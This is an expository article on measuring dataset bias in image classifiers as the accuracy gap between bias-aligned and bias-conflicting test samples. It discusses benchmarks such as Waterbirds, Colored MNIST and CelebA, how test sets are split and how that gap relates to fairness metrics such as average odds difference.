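# Measuring dataset bias as the accuracy gap between bias-aligned and bias-conflicting test samples

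## Biased training data and why ordinary test accuracy hides it

In image classification, dataset bias is a correlation in the training data between the label and an image feature that does not define the label. For example, a collection of bird photographs may show most waterbirds over water and most landbirds over land. A network trained on that collection can learn to classify birds by the background. Researchers often measure the problem by comparing accuracy on test images that keep the usual pairing of bird and background with accuracy on test images that break it. The accuracy gap is the first accuracy minus the second, in percentage points.

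Birds are the standard example, but the problem also occurs in medical imaging. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, a survey by Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), cites networks for recognising pneumonia that relied on metal tokens in chest X-rays from different hospitals instead of on signs of the disease. The survey also lists other names for the problem, including shortcuts, group robustness and simplicity bias.

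### The basic terms

The target attribute is the property a classifier should predict, here the kind of bird. The bias attribute is a property that goes with the label in the training data without defining it, here the background. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) defines a dataset as biased if it meets two conditions. First, knowing some attribute other than the target must leave almost no uncertainty about the label (in symbols, the conditional entropy H(y|b) is near zero, where y is the label and b the bias attribute). Second, a classifier must be able to recognise that attribute. In practice, researchers apply the first condition loosely. They treat data as strongly biased when the label and bias attribute match 95% of the time, although with two equally common classes this leaves about 0.29 bits of uncertainty out of 1.

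A waterbird over water is a bias-aligned sample because its background is the usual one for its label, and a waterbird on land is a bias-conflicting sample. The conflicting share is the percentage of training samples that are bias-conflicting, so a lower share means a stronger bias. In *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022) found that the training sets in earlier experiments held at most 5% conflicting samples. They added a milder setting of 20%, arguing that real datasets can be less skewed.

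A vanilla network is trained in the ordinary way, with no countermeasure against bias. A debiasing method changes the data or the training so that the network's predictions depend less on the bias attribute. Some methods give more weight to the training samples that a deliberately biased network gets wrong. Others create extra bias-conflicting samples, for instance by editing a photograph to place the same bird against a different background.

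### How a classifier picks up the background

An image classifier takes the pixels of an image and returns a label. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters to lower its average error over a set of correctly labelled images. Nothing in this procedure specifies which part of the image the label refers to. If the background agrees with the label on 95% of the training images, a rule based on the background removes most of the error. Ye and colleagues argue that because the average error does not account for the bias attribute (here, the background), training favours that attribute whenever it is relatively easy to learn.

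Nam and colleagues tested whether ease of learning matters by swapping the target and the bias attribute. They coloured handwritten digits so that each digit nearly always had its own colour, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the colour. On test images in which digit and colour were unrelated, the digit network scored 50.34%, against 96.41% for the same kind of network trained on data without the link. The colour network scored 99.97%, against 100%. The link was the same in both cases, but only the digit network lost much accuracy. Nam and colleagues conclude that a bias does harm when the bias attribute is easier to learn than the target, as colour is easier than shape.

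They also tracked the error during training. When the bias was harmful, the error on aligned samples dropped quickly towards zero, while the error on conflicting samples first rose and began to fall only after the model had fitted nearly all the aligned samples. With the roles swapped, the two curves were almost indistinguishable.

### Why a test set of the same kind does not help

The usual way to test a classifier is to hold back part of the collected data, train on the rest and measure accuracy on the held-back part. This can expose a network that has only memorised its training images, but not a bias present throughout the collection, because the held-back images have it too.

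Suppose a test set has 950 aligned images and 50 conflicting ones, and a network uses only the background, predicting "waterbird" whenever there is water. It gets all the aligned images right and all the conflicting images wrong, because the background of a conflicting image always indicates the other of the two classes. Its overall accuracy is 95%, yet on the conflicting images it does worse than random guessing.

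A network that ignores the background and identifies the bird itself, with 92% accuracy wherever the bird is, gets 920 images right. The background network therefore scores higher on the ordinary test, even though it has learned nothing about birds. If half the test images were conflicting, its accuracy would fall to 50%, while the bird network's would stay at 92%.

The arithmetic behind this is a weighted average. Write A for the accuracy on aligned samples and C for the accuracy on conflicting ones. On this test set,

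overall accuracy = 0.95 × A + 0.05 × C.

A drop of 20 points in C lowers overall accuracy by one point, which is easy to mistake for noise. Even a drop from 100% to zero lowers it by only five. The validation set, which developers set aside for choosing settings, has the same weakness if they draw it at random from the training data. Lee and colleagues point out that its average accuracy mainly reflects the aligned samples.

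Trained networks rarely rely on the background alone, but the same pattern appears in a milder form. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset to study it. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto scenes of water or land. In the training set, 95% of each class is on its usual background, and 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, they put each class equally often on both backgrounds so that there would be enough images of the rare combinations to measure accuracy on them. They then weighted the results by the training proportions to get the overall accuracy an ordinary test set would have given.

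Their vanilla network had an average accuracy of 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background, was 60.0%. The network classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, the rarest group. But it learned nothing from those 56 images that carried over reliably to new images of waterbirds on land.

Two variations in the same study show that average accuracy can hide large changes in worst-group accuracy. With a strong penalty on large parameter values, the vanilla network's average accuracy was 95.7% and its worst-group accuracy was 21.3%. After a single pass through the training data, the figures were 93.8% and 6.7%. Across these two settings and the original one, average accuracy varied by 3.5 points and worst-group accuracy by more than 53.

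Newer experiments show the same pattern. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, found that an ordinarily trained network had 74.1% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds. On a variant of Waterbirds that adds a watermark as a second bias attribute, such a network reached 98.9% accuracy on data like the training set but 66.5% on the worst group. On UrbanCars, a dataset of car pictures that also has two bias attributes, worst-group accuracy was 20.0%.

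### Two senses of "dataset bias"

"Dataset bias" also has an older meaning that applies to whole datasets. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) tested whether a computer could tell which dataset an image came from, a game they called "Name That Dataset". They trained a simple classifier on 1,000 images from each of 12 popular datasets. The best version was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. They inferred that each dataset has an identifiable "signature".

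Some of this is harmless, since one dataset may contain city streets and another countryside. But the classifier could still tell the datasets apart when given only cropped pictures of cars. It identified the right one of five 61% of the time, against 20% by chance. Some datasets had more side views, and others had more racing cars.

Torralba and Efros also trained recognition systems on one dataset and tested them on the others. When the task was to decide whether an image contained a car, the average score fell from 53.4% on test images from the same dataset to 27.5% on the other datasets. Like the accuracy gap, this drop is a difference between two test results, but it compares separate datasets and involves no named bias attribute.

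Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the naming game with modern networks and three very large collections of web images. Accuracy was 84.7%, against 33.3% by chance. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that much of this success comes from image resolution rather than content, because resolution differs between the collections and leaves traces even after resizing. They find it odd that, in Liu and He's results, a network with only 7,000 parameters scored 72.4% while human experts averaged 45.4%. When Saleknia and Sabokrou grouped the images by content, without training on the dataset names, the groups matched the collections at close to chance level. Their grouping depends on how another network represents content, and they concede that it may miss specialised differences.

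The older sense of dataset bias is measured by how accurately a classifier identifies the collection a sample came from, which requires at least two collections. The accuracy gap requires only one training set, along with a task and a bias attribute. A dataset can have much more of one kind of bias than the other. Waterbirds, for example, would have a strong link between bird type and background even if nobody could tell its pictures from those of another bird collection. Liu and He treat social bias, such as gender or race bias within one dataset, as a separate notion. They note that a set of indoor furniture pictures would be mostly free of social bias but would represent the world very poorly. Social bias can overlap with the bias that the accuracy gap measures, as when gender is the bias attribute.

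### The recurring test beds

Work on the gap often uses the same seven image datasets. In most of them, the experimenters set the link between label and bias attribute themselves, so they can vary the share of conflicting samples and know which samples conflict. *BiasEdit* (Seo, Park and colleagues, 2026) still uses three of the seven (Colored MNIST, BFFHQ and Waterbirds) and describes its benchmarks as relatively small but controlled and interpretable.

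- Colored MNIST consists of handwritten digits. The digit is the target and its colour the bias: each of the ten digits has a usual colour, and conflicting samples take one of the other nine. Common conflicting shares are 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5%.
- Corrupted CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs in ten object classes. The object is the target, and the bias is a type of image degradation, such as frost or pixelation, that usually accompanies that class. The conflicting shares are the same as for Colored MNIST.
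- BFFHQ, short for Biased FFHQ, consists of photographs of faces, with age as the target and gender as the bias. In the version of Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*, most of the women are young (10 to 29) and most of the men old (40 to 59), with a conflicting share of 0.5%. On test faces that follow this pattern, a vanilla network in *BiaSwap* (2021) scored 98.60%.
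- Waterbirds has the kind of bird as target and the background as bias, with a conflicting share of 5% in the original version.
- BAR, for biased action recognition, comes from Nam and colleagues and has 2,595 photographs of six actions. The action is the target and the place the bias. The training images show each action in its typical place, such as climbing on a rock wall, and the test images show it elsewhere. Later versions move some atypical images into the training set.
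- CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities. The usual target is whether the hair is blond, with gender as the bias. Nobody built this link in: of 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men. The vanilla network of Sagawa and colleagues averaged 94.8% here and 41.1% on the worst group.
- UrbanCars comes from Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. The target is whether a car is of an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. There are two bias attributes, the background and a second object beside the car (a fire hydrant, say, or a cow), and each matches the label in 95% of the training images. Both match in 90.25% of them and neither in 0.25%. The remaining 9.5% follow one bias and break the other, so a plain division into aligned and conflicting samples does not fit them.

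## How a test set is split into aligned and conflicting samples

Nam and colleagues split the test set using a rule, g_b, that predicts the label from the bias attribute alone. A sample is bias-aligned if g_b classifies it correctly and bias-conflicting otherwise. For Waterbirds, g_b predicts a waterbird when the background is water and a landbird when it is land. For Colored MNIST, g_b maps each of ten colours to one digit.

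Since g_b is a fixed rule and involves no trained network, the split is the same for every network under test. It does depend on the training data, which determine which attribute usually occurs with each label. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, 2026) defines a sample as aligned if its bias attribute agrees with the dominant correlation between attribute and label in the training data. A waterbird on land is conflicting for a network trained on Waterbirds, but it would be aligned for one trained on a collection in which most waterbirds stood on land.

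In the controlled datasets of Nam and colleagues, classes and bias values are paired one to one. With this pairing, the split stays the same if the target and the bias attribute are swapped. A young woman is an aligned sample in BFFHQ whether the task is to predict age or gender. *Mitigating Dataset Bias by Using Per-sample Gradient* (2022) has a BFFHQ figure with gender as the target and age as the bias, the reverse of the usual roles, but its aligned and conflicting groups are the standard ones.

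### A looser wording and where it fails

Some papers define aligned and conflicting samples by whether the bias attribute is present. Hu, Tu and Sang (2023), in *Echoes*, describe aligned samples as those "with biased features" and conflicting samples as those "without biased features". This wording works for their example of birds in the sky and birds on land because the example involves only one class.

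The looser wording can fail badly with two classes. If water is the biased feature in Waterbirds, every landbird ends up in the wrong set. A landbird on land counts as conflicting because the picture has no water, although g_b classifies it correctly. A landbird over water counts as aligned, although g_b gets it wrong. If a test set has equally many birds of each kind on each background, and a network uses only the background, the "aligned" set consists of waterbirds over water, all classified correctly, and landbirds over water, all misclassified. The "conflicting" set is also half right and half wrong. The measured gap is therefore zero, whereas the rule-based split gives a gap of 100 points.

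### Building the two sets

To build a test set, Nam and colleagues first list every combination of target value and bias value, such as "digit 3 in the colour of digit 7". They put the same number of samples in each combination, or cell, which removes any link between the two attributes, and call the result the unbiased evaluation set. They then remove the aligned cells to get the conflicting set.

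With K classes and K bias values there are K² cells, of which K are aligned, so the aligned share is 1/K. With two classes, two of the four cells are aligned, or half the samples. With ten classes, ten of the hundred cells are aligned, so about 1,000 of the 10,000 test images in Colored MNIST are aligned and 9,000 are conflicting. *Looking at Model Debiasing through the Lens of Anomaly Detection* (Pastore, Ciranni and colleagues, 2024) describes the Corrupted CIFAR-10 test set as 90% conflicting, and the BFFHQ and Waterbirds test sets as half aligned and half conflicting.

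In an unbiased test set, the colour should give no information about the digit, so with ten classes, nine samples in ten are conflicting. If half the images were aligned, someone who saw only the colour could name the digit half the time, against one time in ten by guessing. Because most samples in the unbiased set are conflicting, its average accuracy mostly reflects accuracy on conflicting samples.

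Experimenters who make their own images can easily put the same number in each cell. Those who use existing photographs are limited to what the dataset contains, and CelebA has few blond men. Nam and colleagues tested on the 19,867 images of the official validation split, measured accuracy separately in each of the four cells and averaged the four figures. This gives every cell the same weight, though the accuracy for blond men is still measured on few images. Waterbirds is partly balanced. Half of each class is on each background, but there are more landbirds than waterbirds, so landbirds count for more in both the aligned and the conflicting accuracy.

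### Cases that fit the definition badly

The one-to-one pairing can fit the data poorly even with two classes. In CelebA, it links blond hair with women and other hair colours with men, so both dark-haired women and blond men count as conflicting samples. Blond men are rare in the training data but dark-haired women are common, so the conflicting accuracy combines results for two groups with very different amounts of training data.

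When a dataset has two bias attributes, a sample can match on one but not the other. Hu and colleagues trained networks to tell whether a CelebA face is smiling, with gender and age as bias attributes, each skewed to 95%. They count young women as aligned, and treat partial matches (old women and young men) as conflicting, along with old men. This grouping can hold for only one of the two classes, because an attribute equally common among smiling and unsmiling faces would predict neither. For the other class, g_b would make old men the aligned group. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) also treats partial matches as conflicting on Multi-Color MNIST, where each digit has one usual background colour on the left and another on the right. An image is conflicting if at least one of the colours is unusual.

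Under this strict reading, aligned samples become scarce in a test set with equal cells:

| Test set | Cells | Aligned cells | Aligned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes, one bias attribute (BFFHQ) | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Two classes, two bias attributes (CelebA with gender and age) | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Ten classes, one bias attribute (Colored MNIST) | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Ten classes, two bias attributes (Multi-Color MNIST) | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |

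The conflicting set also becomes a mixture of images that break one pairing and images that break both. In Multi-Color MNIST, these make up 18% and 81% of the test images, respectively, if the two colours vary independently. A network that relies only on the left colour would do well on some of these "conflicting" images. Both research teams that work with two attributes therefore also split the data more finely. Hu and colleagues measure the effect of gender by comparing young women with young men, and old women with old men, to hold age fixed. On UrbanCars, Mertia and colleagues report the worst accuracy separately for groups with an unusual background, with an unusual object and with both.

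Other attributes vary by degree. A photograph of an otter may be mostly water or have a small puddle in one corner, and a yes-or-no split puts both in the same group. In Corrupted CIFAR-10, the split likewise ignores how severely an image is degraded. Nam and colleagues varied that severity over four levels while keeping the conflicting share at 1%. The vanilla network's accuracy on the unbiased set fell from 35.37% at the lowest level to 22.72% at the highest, although the split was the same throughout. Some of that fall may be because heavy degradation makes the objects harder to recognise.

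BAR, the action dataset, combines several of these difficulties. Its photographs had no place labels, so Nam and colleagues had crowd workers sort them by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether a fishing picture shows the surface of a body of water. For fishing and vaulting, the workers were told to report no clue unless water or sky filled more than 90% of the background, which turns a matter of degree into a category. The sorting produced 1,941 training images and 654 test images. Nam and colleagues reason that most images without the typical place will be conflicting, so they call the test set only "similar to" a set of conflicting samples.

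These images also differ from the conflicting samples of Waterbirds, in which the background is typical of the wrong class, as when a waterbird appears on land. *Mitigating Dataset Bias by Using Per-sample Gradient* gives examples from BAR that include climbing on an ice cliff, diving indoors and throwing in a cave, and none of these places is typical of another action in the dataset. A network that used only the background would do worse than chance on the conflicting samples of Waterbirds but might do no worse than chance on those of BAR.

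Because BAR has no place labels and almost no aligned test images, studies that use it cannot report a gap. Pastore and colleagues give a single average for that reason, and Mertia and colleagues give overall and worst-group accuracy. *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts* (2024) reports accuracy for each action on what it calls the "unbiased test set" of BAR, with an average of 68.00% for the vanilla network at a conflicting share of 1%. If the test images are the original ones, this number is close to the accuracy on conflicting samples and should not be compared with accuracies from test sets with equally sized cells.

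### Splitting without labels

Labelling the bias attribute takes work, and often nobody knows in advance what the attribute is. Researchers have tried several ways around this.

One way to obtain g_b is to train a model on only the biased part of the input. *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference* (Asael, Ziegler and Belinkov, 2021) does this with text. The task is to decide whether a premise sentence implies a hypothesis sentence, contradicts it or does neither. A model should need both sentences, but words such as "not" in the hypothesis are associated with the label "contradiction". On the SNLI dataset, a model given only the hypothesis was right 70.82% of the time, about twice the rate of guessing. The test items that such a model gets wrong form the "hard" subset.

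Asael and colleagues subtract accuracy on the hard subset from accuracy on the whole test set. For an ordinary model built on the language model BERT, the difference was 90.49% minus 80.55%, or 9.94 points. This is smaller than the gap between aligned and conflicting samples because the whole test set includes the hard items. If a share h of the test set is hard, and accuracy is A on the aligned items and C on the hard ones, whole-set accuracy is (1 − h)A + hC, and subtracting C leaves (1 − h)(A − C). Here h is about 0.29, the error rate of the hypothesis-only model, so 9.94 points correspond to a gap of about 14.

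The method assumes that the biased part of the input can be separated from the rest, and that the bias-only model's correct answers come from the bias. But with three possible labels, the model will also get many items right by chance. Two bias-only models can also disagree. The hard subset of SNLI contains the items that an earlier study's bias-only model got wrong, yet the model trained by Asael and colleagues got 32.09% of them right.

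Some debiasing methods reweight training images using the errors of a deliberately biased network. The same errors could split a test set of photographs, with misclassified images counted as conflicting. Hu and colleagues found that these networks eventually memorise the few conflicting samples, which seriously weakens the approach. By the end of training on CelebA, an ordinary network made almost no errors on them. Stopping training early instead leaves many errors on aligned samples. If 9,950 of 10,000 images are aligned and the network misclassifies 2% of them, the "conflicting" set will contain 199 aligned images and at most 50 that actually conflict.

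Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, rank images instead of dividing them, which suits attributes that vary by degree. They start from a network whose internal features are relatively easy to interpret. For each class in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they pick the five features that contribute most to recognising it. People then look at the images that activate each feature most strongly and decide whether it belongs to the object or is spurious. Of 5,000 pairs of class and feature, they marked 630 as spurious, spread over 357 classes. The spuriosity of an image x is the average, over the spurious features i of its class, of

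(r_i(x) − μ_i) / σ_i,

where r_i(x) is how strongly feature i responds to the image, and μ_i and σ_i are the mean and standard deviation of that response within the class. The gap for a class is then accuracy on the ten highest-ranked validation images minus accuracy on the ten lowest. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so the 30 in the middle belong to neither set.

This approach assumes that the important cues show up as single features of one network, and that people can tell which of them are spurious. It also measures how strongly a cue is present, which fits the looser wording. The gap was negative in 15.7% of the classes. For example, networks were on average 54.2% less accurate on the car-wheel images with the strongest spurious cue, the body of a car, because that cue also points to the classes of car. Many of those images would be conflicting samples under the rule-based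 definition, although they rank highest for the cue.

The third approach names the attribute. In *Say My Name*, Ciranni, Molinaro and colleagues (2024) take images that a network assigns to a given class, both correctly and incorrectly, and use a second model to caption each one. They collect words that occur in at least 15% of the captions and rank them by how close their meaning is to what distinguishes that class's captions. For Waterbirds, the top words included "tree" and "forest" for landbirds and "sea" and "ocean" for waterbirds. For CelebA, the top word for blond hair was "woman".

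Before keywords can be used to divide a test set, someone has to judge whether each word names a bias or part of the target, and then label each image for it. The method also assumes that the captions mention the cue and that the correctly and incorrectly classified images share it because of the bias. Any search through a network's errors needs enough errors on images where the cue is missing or misleading. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) found its own label-free method less reliable on images with the same bias as the network, because there were few such errors.

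### How sorting errors change the gap

All these methods put some samples in the wrong set. Suppose a fraction e1 of the "aligned" set is really conflicting and a fraction e2 of the "conflicting" set is really aligned. Suppose also that the misplaced samples are neither easier nor harder for the network than others of their true kind. The measured accuracies are then

A′ = (1 − e1)A + e1·C

C′ = (1 − e2)C + e2·A

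and subtracting the second from the first gives

A′ − C′ = (1 − e1 − e2)(A − C).

A network with 95% accuracy on truly aligned samples and 60% on truly conflicting ones has a true gap of 35 points. If 2% of the samples in the aligned group are actually conflicting (e1 = 0.02) and 20% of those in the conflicting group are actually aligned (e2 = 0.20), the measured accuracies are 94.3% and 67%. The measured gap is then 27.3 points, or 0.78 times the true one. This factor, 1 − e1 − e2, is the same for every network tested on the same split, so ranking networks by gap gives the same order as long as e1 + e2 is below 1. If the sum is 1, as it is on average for a random split, the measured gap is zero. If the sum is above 1, the measured gap has the wrong sign.

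Fairness researchers use the same result for differences between groups of people. Lamy and colleagues (2019), in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, studied groups that are each contaminated with members of the other. *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Fair Classification without Sensitive Attribute Access* (2023) restates their finding that the measured difference is (1 − α − β) times the true one, where α and β are the two contamination rates.

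Existing methods for finding conflicting samples make enough errors to shrink the measured gap considerably. Pastore and colleagues report how well several methods find conflicting training samples, using the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged samples that are truly conflicting with the share of conflicting samples that are flagged. On Waterbirds, their own method scored 0.70 and two older ones scored 0.42 and 0.36. If the two shares are equal, a score of 0.70 means that 30% of the flagged samples are actually aligned. If 5% of all samples are conflicting, about 1.6% of the unflagged samples are conflicting too, so the measured gap would be about 0.68 times the true one. With a score of 0.42, it would be about 0.39 times the true one.

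These factors hold only if sorting errors are unrelated to whether the tested network is correct, and splits made by another network are likely to break that condition. The sorting network may misclassify a blurred picture of a waterbird over water and so put it in the "conflicting" set, where the tested network will probably get it wrong too. A very clear picture of a waterbird on land may end up in the "aligned" set, and the tested network will probably get it right, so both errors widen the gap.

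Sorting errors can also create a gap where none exists. For example, a network that ignores the background might get 90% of 1,000 aligned images and 90% of 1,000 conflicting images right. The sorting network mistakenly puts 100 hard aligned images, of which the tested network gets 40 right, in the "conflicting" set, and 100 easy conflicting images, all of which it gets right, in the "aligned" set. The tested network's accuracy is now 96% on the "aligned" set and 84% on the "conflicting" set, a gap of 12 points instead of zero. In the extreme case, the conflicting set is defined as the images the tested network gets wrong, and the gap is always 100 points.

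Ciranni and colleagues report an aligned accuracy of 84.57% and a conflicting accuracy of 5.47% on a mixture of ordinary ImageNet validation images and ImageNet-A, a collection of 7,500 photographs that image classifiers systematically get wrong. Their overall accuracy of 50.67% is consistent with counting all 10,000 ordinary images of the same 200 classes as aligned and all of ImageNet-A as conflicting. If they split the images this way, much of the 79.1-point gap comes from how the images were chosen. They also found errors in this mixture that they do not attribute to bias. The network often confused nails with mushrooms, but the keywords for nails, such as "metal" and "rusted", described nails well enough. Looking at the photographs, they saw that many of the nails and mushrooms had the same shape, a bulge on top of a thin body.

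## The gap defined, and how it relates to other measures

To compute the gap, divide the number of correctly classified aligned test samples, n_A, by the number of aligned test samples, N_A. Do the same for the conflicting samples and subtract:

A = n_A / N_A

C = n_C / N_C

G = A − C

Lee and colleagues use these counts too, although they combine the two accuracies into a harmonic mean instead of subtracting them.

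Suppose a Colored MNIST test set has 1,000 aligned and 9,000 conflicting digits, and a network correctly classifies 980 of the aligned digits and 4,500 of the conflicting ones. Then the aligned accuracy A is 98%, the conflicting accuracy C is 50%, and the gap G is 48 points. G is unaffected by conflicting digits being nine times as common, because each accuracy is computed within its own group. Overall accuracy, which does depend on the mix, is 54.8%.

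G is a difference in percentage points, so it does not show how high the two accuracies are. The gap is 10 points whether accuracy falls from 98% on bias-aligned samples to 88% on bias-conflicting ones or from 20% to 10%, though in the second case the network is only half as accurate on the bias-conflicting samples.

### Range and sign

G runs from −100 to +100. It reaches +100 only if the network gets every aligned sample right and every conflicting sample wrong, as it would if it predicted the label from the bias attribute alone.

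A gap of zero means the network is equally accurate on both kinds of sample, whether that accuracy is high or low. A perfect network has a gap of zero, and one that guesses at random has a gap of zero on average. If every combination of label and bias attribute is equally common in the test set, a network that gives every image the same label also has a gap of zero.

A negative gap means that the network does better on conflicting samples. With two classes, a gap of −100 means that it always predicts the class not associated with the background. A debiasing method could produce a negative gap by weighting the rare conflicting samples so heavily that the network learns the reverse rule.

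Mean accuracy M limits how large the gap G can be. Bias-aligned accuracy, A = M + G/2, and bias-conflicting accuracy, C = M − G/2, must both lie between 0 and 100%, so a network with a mean accuracy of 90% cannot have a gap of more than 20 points in either direction. At a mean accuracy of 60%, the limit is 80 points. A gap of 15 points is therefore close to the maximum at 90% mean accuracy but modest at 60%.

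The sign also depends on pairing the attribute with the right class. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, studied COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects. Cats appear in 4% of the photographs but in only 1% of those that show a tie, and the network had learned to associate cats with the absence of a tie. The aligned photographs are those with a tie and no cat, or a cat and no tie. Subtracting the detection rate for ties without a cat from the rate for ties with a cat would give a negative number, even though the network relies on the usual pairing and A − C is positive.

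### The same quantity in fairness research

With two classes, the gap splits into two familiar error measures. We call one class positive and assume that the bias attribute usually occurs with it, as water does with waterbirds. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of positive samples that the network labels positive. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of negative samples that it labels positive. The subscript 1 marks samples with the bias attribute, and 0 marks samples without it.

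The aligned samples are the positives with the attribute, on which accuracy is TPR₁, and the negatives without it, on which accuracy is 1 − FPR₀. The conflicting samples are the positives without the attribute, with accuracy TPR₀, and the negatives with it, with accuracy 1 − FPR₁. If the test set has equally many samples in each of these four cells, then

A = ½ (TPR₁ + 1 − FPR₀)

C = ½ (TPR₀ + 1 − FPR₁)

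G = ½ [(TPR₁ − TPR₀) + (FPR₁ − FPR₀)].

Both differences measure how much more often the network gives the positive label when the attribute is present. These extra positive labels are correct for waterbirds and wrong for landbirds.

Fairness researchers call this the average odds difference and use it to compare two groups of people. The survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) gives the same formula. The sign depends on which group's rates are subtracted. The software toolkit *AI Fairness 360* (2018) subtracts the privileged group's rates from the unprivileged group's, so a negative value means a higher benefit for the privileged group. If the privileged group's attribute is the one that usually goes with the positive label, the toolkit's value is −G.

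The name comes from equalized odds, a condition under which both rates are the same for the two groups. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes equalized odds from equal opportunity, which requires only equal true-positive rates. A network that satisfies equalized odds has a gap of zero on a test set with equal cells. A gap of zero does not imply equalized odds, however, because two differences of opposite sign can cancel. This is why *Towards A Holistic View of Bias in Machine Learning* (2022) also lists a version with absolute values.

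On a test set with equal cells, G also equals the share of samples with the attribute that the network labels positive, minus the same share for samples without it. Half the samples with the attribute are positive and half negative, so the network labels ½ (TPR₁ + FPR₁) of them positive. For samples without the attribute, the share is ½ (TPR₀ + FPR₀). Subtracting the second share from the first gives the formula for G. Demographic parity, a criterion from fairness research, requires the two shares to be equal.

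The two fairness measures give different results when the test set has the same bias as the training data. Suppose 95% of the birds over water are waterbirds, but only 5% of the birds over land are. A perfect classifier labels 95% of the birds over water and 5% of the birds over land "waterbird", so its rates of positive predictions differ by 90 percentage points. Its average odds difference and its accuracy gap are both zero, because it makes no errors.

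The Waterbirds test set, with its even split of backgrounds but larger number of landbirds, is an intermediate case. If π is the share of waterbirds, then

G = π (TPR₁ − TPR₀) + (1 − π) (FPR₁ − FPR₀).

This still equals the difference in positive predictions, but it is now a weighted average of the two rate differences, with more weight on landbirds mistaken for waterbirds.

A different fairness measure has a confusingly similar description. The 2022 survey found 29 uses of the difference in accuracy between two groups. For birds, that would be accuracy over water minus accuracy over land, which with equal cells is

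½ [(TPR₁ − TPR₀) − (FPR₁ − FPR₀)].

Because of the minus sign in the middle, a network that uses only the background scores zero instead of 100, as it also does under the looser definition of aligned samples.

### Tennis rackets and people

The best-known network of Plumb and colleagues detects tennis rackets in COCO photographs. People appear in 54% of all the photographs and in 99% of those with a racket. When Plumb and colleagues covered up the people in photographs that showed both, the network's answer changed 63% of the time. Its accuracy on unaltered photographs varied as follows, where the figures for photographs with neither object follow from the other published numbers:

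| Photograph shows | Kind of sample | Classified correctly | Labelled "racket" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racket and person | Aligned | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| Racket, no person | Conflicting | 41.2% | 41.2% |
| Person, no racket | Conflicting | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Neither | Aligned | 100.0% | 0.0% |

Plumb and colleagues report two gaps. The recall gap is the difference in true-positive rates, 86.6% minus 41.2%, or 45.4 points. The hallucination gap is the accuracy on photographs with neither object minus the accuracy on photographs with only a person, which equals the difference in false-positive rates. It is 0.5 points.

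With equal cells, A would be 93.3%, C about 70.4% and G about 23 points, which is half the sum of 45.4 and 0.5. The difference in positive prediction rates is the same, since the network would predict a racket in about 43.6% of photographs with people and 20.6% of those without.

The average does not show which kind of error the network makes. A network with a difference of 23 points in both rates would have the same G, but it would falsely detect rackets in at least 23% of the photographs that show people without one. The actual network does so in 0.5% of them, and its errors are mostly missed rackets in photographs without people.

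The average also makes the hallucination gap look negligible, since it adds only a quarter of a point to G, although photographs of people without rackets are so common in COCO that they account for roughly 40% of the network's errors on the original data. Plumb and colleagues therefore measure changes relative to the starting value, so they would count a fall in the hallucination gap from 0.5 to 0.25 points as a 50% reduction.

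Equal cells matter a great deal in this example because only 3% of COCO photographs show a tennis racket. In the natural mix, about 94% of the aligned photographs contain neither object, and nearly all the conflicting ones show a person without a racket. The published shares and the four accuracies in the table give an A of about 99.2% and a C of about 99.5%. The gap is therefore −0.3 points, even though the network misses more than half of the rackets that appear without a person.

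The natural mix also makes it harder to define an aligned sample. Only about 5.5% of the photographs with people contain a racket, so "no racket" is the best guess whether or not a person is present. People are paired with rackets because rackets are more common when people are present, even though a person's presence alone does not predict a racket well.

Rare classes are also difficult because the rates depend on the confidence threshold for reporting an object. The network misses many rackets in both kinds of photograph if the threshold is strict, and finds nearly all of them if it is lax. For imbalanced data, Plumb and colleagues vary the threshold, plot the absolute recall gap against overall recall and take the area under the curve. Their debiasing method, which retrains the network on photographs with objects added or removed, reduced this average recall gap by 14.2% and the corresponding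 hallucination gap by 28.1% across the patterns they had found in COCO.

### Measures that resemble the gap

Several other scores compare accuracy with and without the help of a bias:

| Measure | Formula | Example of use |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | lowest accuracy among the cells | Comparing debiasing methods |
| Drop to a hard set | accuracy on the whole test set − accuracy on its hard subset | Checking whether a text classifier still relies on one part of its input |
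| Spurious gap | accuracy on the k highest-ranked images of a class − accuracy on the k lowest-ranked | Finding classes with misleading cues or wrong labels |
| Perception-accuracy gap | rate of recognising an object with a cue present − rate without it | Testing models that answer questions about images |
| Diff-bias score | accuracy when the evidence fits a stereotype − accuracy when it contradicts one | Testing language models for social bias |

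Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, not a difference between two accuracies. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024) use it in *Out of Spuriousity* to compare their debiasing method with others. Some methods also train for it directly. Delzer and Bender (2026) describe one in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*: Group DRO, which minimises the error of the worst group instead of the average error.

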